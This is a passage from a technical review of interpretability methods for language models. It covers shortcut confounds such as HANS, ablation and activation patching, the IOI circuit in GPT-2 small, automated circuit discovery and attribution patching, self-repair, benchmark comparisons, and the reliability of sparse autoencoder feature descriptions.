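- **Constituent.** Accept any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence, so that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" implies "The actor slept".

Most of the MNLI training pairs to which the three shortcuts applied supported them, so training put little pressure on a model to learn anything better. The overlap shortcut had 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 contradicting ones, the subsequence shortcut had 1,274 and 72, and the constituent shortcut had 1,004 and 58. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradicted the overlap shortcut, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could have handled them with another shortcut, treating an unmatched "not" as a sign of contradiction.

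McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS, that includes cases where the shortcuts and the correct rule give different answers. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in either order, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting implausible sentences. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

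All four models had done well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS they were nearly always right where the shortcuts worked, but scored below 10% in most cases where the shortcuts failed, although guessing would have given 50%. Poor reasoning alone would not produce scores so far below chance. The models must have been using something that systematically points to the wrong answer on these sentences, as the shortcuts do.

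BERT, the strongest of the four models, scored 0% when the conclusion swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", so the results do not show that every model applied one shortcut uniformly. Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it probably had some information about which noun was the subject and did not use it here. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the failures became less severe, which also suggests that the original data caused much of the problem.

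HANS tested models from 2019 and earlier that had been trained on a single dataset for this task, so its results are a poor guide to how often current language models rely on word overlap. But interpretability researchers can mistake one mechanism for another in a model of any age. A researcher looking for BERT's "inference mechanism" with ordinary MNLI pairs could easily have found a mechanism for detecting shared words instead, since the two would give the same answer on most of those pairs.

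Word frequency is a cue that is harder to notice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on a copying task. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to output the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are, but the smallest model got 30.1% right with words from the rarest of four frequency bands and 67.0% with words from the most common band. The larger models scored at least 92.9% in every band. If a researcher compared two prompt formats on the smallest model and one happened to contain rarer words, the effect of word frequency could be mistaken for an effect of format.

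Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so controlling for frequency brings in these cues too. Bayat Makou and colleagues used only lowercase words and matched the spread of word lengths across the four bands, which left 703 words in each. A fifth band of still rarer words had only 97 left after filtering, so they analysed it separately without matching lengths. Stricter matching removes more rival explanations but narrows the range of inputs the result applies to.

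### Checking the sample before looking inside the model

A researcher can apply each simple rule to the whole sample and count how often it gives the right answer. For IOI with both name orders in equal numbers, the first-name rule scores 50%, but "not the last name read" scores 100%, so the templates need more variety. McCoy and colleagues made such counts on MNLI before they built HANS. Counting works only for cues that someone has thought of, so holding some inputs back also helps.

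Which inputs to hold out depends on which failure the researcher wants to detect. The hidden IOI test set in *MIB* contains names and objects that do not occur in the public sets, which would expose a mechanism that works only for particular words. To expose a mechanism that depends on the giver coming last, the researcher has to hold out a whole format, because new names in the same kind of sentence would not reveal it. Mueller and colleagues also phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways, so that a result does not depend on a single wording.

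A researcher who finds no difference between two kinds of prompt needs to know whether the method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a control task to test this. The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines whether the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the query word and copy the word after it, or ignore the earlier text and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

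They trained ten small transformers on an even mixture of the two, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the rules used different parts of the network. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. In these six models, their search method did find different circuits for the two rules. These circuits shared 21% of their combined connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

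This makes a negative result from the same method more credible. However, the control is an easy case because attention heads do one job and MLP blocks do the other. A method that passes it could still miss two rules that share the same heads.

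## Finding the components that matter

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and any of them might contribute to the answer "Mary". The most direct way to test one is ablation, which means removing its contribution, running the model again and measuring how far the logit difference falls. A component's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so removing it means replacing it with another vector, and the result depends on which vector is used.

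The simplest replacement for a head's output is zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value. A head may add nearly the same vector for every input, and later layers may depend on that vector, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to Mary or John. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of sentences. The average removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name the head is copying, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that it is copying a name. They averaged within each template because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a noun in another.

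Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. The replacement is a vector the head actually produces, which may not be true of zero or an average. But a single draw is unreliable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model using 15 alternative prompts for each ablation, and found that the results varied substantially between prompts.

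### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the researcher chooses the source input so that it differs from the base in a known way. Write $m$ for the logit difference, $x_b$ for the base input, $x_s$ for the source input and $h_c$ for the output of component $c$. The effect of the component is

$$E_c = m(x_b) - m\big(x_b \mid do(h_c := h_c(x_s))\big),$$

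and dividing by $m(x_b) - m(x_s)$ expresses it as a share of the whole difference between the two runs.

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the base sentence and −3 on a source sentence in which the two people have swapped roles. Patching one head from the source run into the base run lowers the difference to +1.2. The head's effect is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is 30% of the total possible change of 6. The shares of different heads need not add up to 100%, because one head's effect can depend on the others.

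A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring the logit difference to about zero, which is 50% on this scale. Logit differences well below zero, such as the reversal that Wang and colleagues produced by patching four heads in layers 7 and 8, are harder to explain as damage.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, by running the model on the source sentence and restoring one value from the base run. This tests whether the component's base value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, whereas inserting a source value into the base run tests whether the base value is necessary for the behaviour.

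The two directions of patching give different results when components work together. If the answer requires two heads, inserting a source value into either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough, inserting a source value into one changes nothing, and restoring either one brings the behaviour back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

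### Following a path

The effect $E_c$ includes every route from a component to the output, including indirect ones through later heads. McGrath and colleagues call $E_c$ the total effect (with the opposite sign) and distinguish it from the direct effect, which they measure by holding everything else at its base value:

$$D_c = m(x_b) - m\big(x_b \mid do(h_c := h_c(x_s),\ M := M(x_b))\big),$$

where $M$ stands for all the other components. A head that works only by redirecting later heads has a direct effect of zero, however large its total effect is.

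Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, through one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the base and source sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Run the base sentence again with the sender's output replaced by its source value and all other heads frozen at their base outputs. The MLP blocks can still respond. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
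3. Run the base sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference. All later parts respond as usual.

In path patching, the receiver can be the final residual stream or one of the inputs to another head. When it is the final residual stream, the method measures something close to a direct effect. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Path patching takes more compute than ordinary patching because there are many more sender-receiver pairs than heads, but it can show which heads pass information to which.

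### The circuit for indirect objects

The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit fall into seven classes. The table lists the classes in the order information flows, from the early layers to the late ones, using the running example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
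| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by a different route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
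| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | replaces the Name Movers when they are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found the classes in roughly the reverse order, working backwards from the answer. They began with each head as sender and the final residual stream as receiver, which identified the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers. To check that the Name Movers copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name, applied a head's output matrices and the unembedding to it, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For all three heads, the name itself was among the top five in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers instead lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues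 speculate that this hedges the model's predictions, reducing its loss when its first choice is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each earlier position. It then copies a third vector, the value, from the positions that match. The second "John" comes after "Mary", so the key at "Mary" cannot contain the information that John is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, and found four using path patching. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four heads S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

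S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John" (51% of their attention on average), yet their output depends on where the first "John" was. Some earlier head must therefore have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values identified four heads at that position. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it, "went".

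This second pattern is typical of induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had described earlier. If a text contains A followed by B, an induction head attends to B when A appears again and raises the score of B as the next word. In IOI sentences, these heads also supply the S-Inhibition Heads with the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues found three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), with less clear attention patterns, by patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' keys.

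An induction head can find "went" only if something at that position records that the previous word was "John". Wang and colleagues found the two previous token heads by patching into the keys of the induction heads at "went".

They also tested these early heads on sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, which contain no names or sentences. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the same token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test, so the evidence for its role is weaker.

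A further experiment supports the claim that the early heads send a position. Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with activations from sentences where the repeated name first occurred in a different place. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the names but not the places, it fell by less than 8% as much. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference barely changed (from 3.56 to 3.57) when the source sentences had longer openings but the same distance between the two Johns.

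The circuit keeps 87% of the model's average logit difference when mean ablation removes the other heads. However, Wang and colleagues did not work out what determines the S-Inhibition Heads' attention, and they did not have time to fully check the weights of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

### Searching all the connections automatically

In this work people had to decide at each stage which receivers to investigate next. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search. It treats the network as a graph whose edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another's input. Starting at the output and moving back towards the input, it replaces the value on each edge with the value from the source run. If this hardly changes the model's predictions, ACDC deletes the edge for good. More exactly, it deletes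 edge $e$ from the current graph $H$ if

$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau,$$

where $D$ measures how far the predictions of the pruned network are from those of the full model, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A low threshold leaves a large circuit and a high threshold a small one.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, and ACDC has to run the model at least once for each. This becomes impractical in a model with many more heads and layers. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC deletes the one it tries first, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep the other. The finished circuit therefore doesn't show that the deleted edge would also have been enough.

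### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating the effect of every patch at once. Training software can calculate the gradient of the logit difference, which is its rate of change with respect to each internal value. If the logit difference changed at a constant rate between the base value and the source value, the effect of a patch would be the size of the change multiplied by the gradient:

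$$E_c \approx \big(h_c(x_b) - h_c(x_s)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_c}\bigg|_{x_b}.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input.

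The approximation fails when the rate of change is far from constant, as it often is in attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's matching score is 6 higher than the second's in the base run and 6 lower in the source run. The patch then reduces the head's attention to the first position from 99.8% to 0.2%. But at the base value, the slope is only 0.0025, because the attention is already so close to 100%. The first-order estimate of the drop is therefore 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, while the true drop is 0.995.

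EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points on the way from source to base:

$$E_c \approx \big(h_c(x_b) - h_c(x_s)\big)\cdot \frac1Z \sum_{i=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_c}\bigg|_{x_s + \frac{i}{Z}(x_b - x_s)},$$

where the points lie on a straight line between the vectors that represent the two inputs. In the attention example, five points spaced evenly between −6 and 6 give an estimate of 0.98. The method is still cheap, since its cost grows with the number of points and not with the number of components. A variant interpolates the internal values layer by layer instead of the inputs, which multiplies the cost by the number of layers.

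*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares such estimates with exact patching. The largest error it reports on the IOI heads is for 4.11, a Previous Token Head whose effect attribution patching underestimates by a factor of 4.4. One would expect errors on such a head because it influences the answer by changing where the Induction Heads attend. On another task, in which GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one, attribution patching found 70.1% of the five most important heads on average, and integrated gradients with ten steps found 73.0%. A correction that also accounts for how the gradient changes raised this to 83.2%. The correction also improved whole circuits in most of the settings tested, though not for IOI on the model Gemma 2.

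### When one component covers for another

All these methods, even when calculated exactly, can miss components that substitute for each other. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two signals, $y = \max(a, b)$, and both equal 2. Setting either signal to zero leaves $y$ at 2, but setting both to zero reduces $y$ to 0. Someone who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination would solve the problem, but $n$ components have $2^n$ combinations, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone.

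Wang and colleagues saw a version of this when they ablated all three Name Movers at once. They expected the model to lose most of its ability, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the Name Movers still disabled, they searched again for heads that directly affect the output and selected eight new ones as Backup Name Movers. Four of these behave much like weaker Name Movers even in the intact model. The other four vary in behaviour, and two of them attend equally to both names. The Negative Name Movers also contributed to the recovery, because they pushed "Mary" down less than before, and head 10.7 began to push it up.

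Unlike the two equal signals in the toy example, the backup heads change what they do when another head is ablated. A researcher therefore cannot find all of them by measuring the intact model more carefully, and the effect of ablating a head underestimates what that head contributed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so would favour networks with backups. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

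McGrath and colleagues gave a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of whatever they took from it. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally push the favoured answer down did so less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A straight-line fit between a layer's direct effect and the compensation was closest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance.

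Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the right answer and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads in all the model families they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

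Part of this repair requires no backup component. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens it, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the remaining logits grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

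If the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that this figure is rough. Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference, because it multiplies only the difference, and 2% of a difference of 3.5 is only 0.07.

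The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most, zero ablation shortened the stream every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resample ablation 90.66% of the time. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation step while ablating or avoiding zero ablation.

Another part of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what an earlier head has written. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often account for much of the repair, but they differ from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

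Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads may be able to move a name, and that the earliest one to do so may also leave a signal that the name has been moved. Some backups would then be ordinary name-moving heads rather than spares. When Rushing and Nanda gave the Backup Name Movers the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive, the backups began to move names too. But induction and previous-token heads do not seem to have such substitutes, so this explanation cannot describe the whole network.

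Partial repair is often tolerable when the goal is only to list the important heads. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and a head that keeps 30% of a large effect will still stand out. Heads near the threshold are more of a problem, since a search may include one and miss another only because the second has a better backup. Repeating the search after each round of ablation, as Wang and colleagues did, helps find heads that the first round missed.

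### How the methods compare

The MIB benchmark compares these methods on the same tasks and models. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and ablate the rest by substituting values from source inputs. They then measure how much of the full model's logit difference each circuit recovers. CMD is the average distance from full recovery, so zero is best. CPR is the average recovery, so higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out parts like the Negative Name Movers may produce a larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does.

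The table gives CMD scores from the 2025 paper for settings in which exact patching was affordable.

| Method | Cost | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | one run per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | a few passes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
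| EAP | a few passes | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | about 5 times EAP | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating internal values | 5 times the number of layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on the inputs does best on average across both scores and all tasks. The version that interpolates internal values scores best in the last two columns, but it takes more computation and did worse on school science questions with Llama 3.1. Choosing whole components scores poorly, partly because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing connections towards the circuit's size.

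Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though it involves no approximation. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may partly explain the result. It also measures each edge separately, and the effect of removing thousands of edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. The gradient methods share this weakness, so estimating each edge's effect more accurately does not guarantee a better circuit.

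Later in 2025, three teams submitted eight methods to a public competition based on MIB (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The best CPR scores came from averaging three versions of EAP with a method that learns which edges to prune. For IOI on GPT-2 small, this combination scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on the inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team did well on CMD by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training examples. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, their method scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP at 0.09, though that task has only 50 test questions.

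The highest score so far comes from a method that learns the importance of all components together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give each component $c$ a score $s_c$ and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1, $\alpha_c = \sigma(s_c + \theta_k)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function and $\theta_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
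3. Run the base sentence with each component's output replaced by $\alpha_c h_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,h_c(x_s)$, and adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

One set of scores therefore gives circuits of every size, each contained in the next. The method changes many components at once during training, so it can partly account for how they interact. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard in September 2026, where the next entry scored 1.95.

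This is a large lead, but an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. The method trains on the logit difference, the quantity that CPR rewards, so it is good at finding components that promote the answer and omitting those that oppose it. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally arrives at "Mary" also needs the opposing components. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because it gives most of its weight to large circuits and because very high recovery at one size can hide poor recovery at another. They propose a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts only whether the right answer still beats its rival. On that measure, their standard method is sometimes ahead of integrated gradients and sometimes slightly behind, depending on whether the components are whole blocks, connections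 or neurons.

They also compared how different methods rank the same components. The weaker gradient methods gave rankings largely similar to theirs for attention heads, but clearly different for MLP blocks.

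## Working out what a component or feature represents

A search for components can show that a neuron in GPT-2 small affects the score of "Mary" without revealing what the neuron responds to. It might be active on repeated names, on all names, or on any word that follows a comma. The usual way to find out is to run the model on a large collection of text and look for what the inputs that activate the neuron have in common:

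1. Record the neuron's activation at every token and collect the passages where it is highest.
2. Write a short description of what these passages share, such as "mentions of coffee". Large models have too many neurons and features for people to do this by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions.
3. Give the description to a language model, have it predict where the neuron will be active in passages that played no part in step 2, and compare its predictions with the recorded activations.

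The last step is to score the description. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) use the probability that a passage where a feature is active gets a higher prediction than one where it is inactive, so guessing scores 0.5. For the same 100 features of the model Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.55 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model made the predictions, and 0.67 when the roles were reversed. A low score may therefore reflect the models that write and test the description, not just the feature.

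### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Step 2 often fails for single neurons because the inputs that activate them share no property. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

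Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions at 120° to one another:

$$A = (0,\ 1), \qquad B = (-0.87,\ -0.5), \qquad C = (0.87,\ -0.5).$$

The second neuron takes the value −0.5 for both B and C, so no single concept describes it. But taking the dot product of the layer's state with each feature's direction can still tell the features apart. If only B is present, the products are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, and discarding the negative values leaves B. If all three are present, their directions sum to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at a time.

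A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions by relying on this sparsity. From an internal state $h$ it computes a longer list of feature activations $z$, and from these it rebuilds the state as $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

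Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, which grows with the sum of the activations, pushes most of the rest to zero. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used TopK SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* to rewrite the 768 numbers of GPT-2's residual stream in terms of 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at once.

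This objective depends only on how accurately the SAE reconstructs the state and how sparingly it uses its features. It does not guarantee that a person can describe a feature or that the model uses it.

### Descriptions that hold in only one dataset

The passages that most strongly activate a unit depend on which text the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) demonstrated this with neurons in BERT's final layer. Among 164,246 sentences from a set of Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 seemed to share a clear theme. The top sentences from another dataset suggested a different theme, and those from a collection of books suggested a third.

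Polysemantic neurons could easily produce this result. A neuron that responds to both dates and song titles would look like a date neuron in a dataset with no song titles. Bolukbasi and colleagues also consider that a direction may line up with a concept only within one dataset. They call this a dataset-level concept direction, as opposed to a global one. In either case, scoring the description on held-out passages from the same dataset would not expose the error, because those passages have the same gaps.

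One precaution is to count how many sources the top passages come from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for neurons that promote a particular next word, using a collection assembled from many smaller datasets, and finds at least two sources in every set of top passages. Two is not many, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations occurred in only one kind of text. Artificial inputs would avoid the dependence on a collection, but *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) notes that they are often ungrammatical, so a neuron may respond to some oddity in them, such as repetition, rather than to the concept.

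### Descriptions that miss the role of context

SAE features were meant to be easier to describe than neurons, and some of them are. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, with descriptions written by the language model o4-mini. One feature, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active around coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily as sentences became more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

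Other descriptions were wrong in ways that only became clear when the researchers changed the context:

| Description | Where the feature was active |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | on the word fragment "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | on "exposure" in any sense, including the photographic one |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word was "poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
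| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | on about 97% of all tokens |

The "coff" error probably comes from word frequency. People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so a model that reads only the top passages may never see the word "coffin". The feature's effects matched the fragment "coff" rather than the description. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

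Descriptions were also a poor guide to how features differ. Layer 18 has five features whose descriptions mention coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each description, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee, and measured the activation of all five features on every set. The feature with the matching description was the most active on only two of the five sets.

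These are hand-picked examples from one model, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge. They don't establish how common such errors are, but they show that a researcher can easily expose an error by putting the same word in a different context or a different word in the same context.

### Convincing descriptions of an untrained network

A description can predict a feature's activity without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic methods produced plausible descriptions of the resulting features too.

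A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so an SAE can devote a direction to the vectors for "coffee", and the description "the word coffee" will then predict that feature's activity well. The description matches the text that activates the feature, but no part of the network has learned to use this information. A good score for a trained model therefore means little without a comparison to the score for an untrained copy. The same control is also useful for circuits.

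Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model, freezing encoders and decoders at their random starting values. According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), these SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones at editing the model's behaviour and at predicting labels from a few features. If so, success on those two tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

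### Features that change with the training seed

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If an SAE recovered the model's own features, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than those trained with the $\lVert z\rVert_1$ penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the internal state, but not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

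Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another run if some feature there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. If feature $i$ recurs in $X_i$ of the other 95 runs, its estimated probability of reappearing is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, though the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

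The unstable features, which recurred in at most 5% of runs, tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of runs. Removing unstable features also affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features because they are active less often.

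Unstable features are not necessarily noise, because two SAEs can describe the same region of the internal state using different axes. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another finds

$$\tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2).$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, so none recurs by the 0.7 rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned approximated the corresponding subspace in other runs well. In such cases it makes more sense to interpret the subspace than any single direction in it.

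### How very large activations distort the ranking

Researchers often study the features whose removal most damages the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan found that these features were less reproducible than features in general in five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. On average, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features had a match in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features.

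They trace this to massive activations, unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of them, a single direction $v$ accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. An SAE can rebuild a large value along this direction, say $100v$, with one feature that points along $v$. It can also use two features that each point partly elsewhere:

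$$100\,v = 70.7\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} \;+\; 70.7\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2},$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. The $u$ parts cancel, so the result is exact whichever $u$ the SAE ends up with, and each run can end up with a different one. If two runs choose perpendicular $u$s, their features have a cosine of only 0.5 and do not match.

The same cancellation makes these features look important. Removing the first of the pair leaves $50v - 50u$, which contains a large component along $u$ that was never in the model's state. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature at right angles to $v$. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

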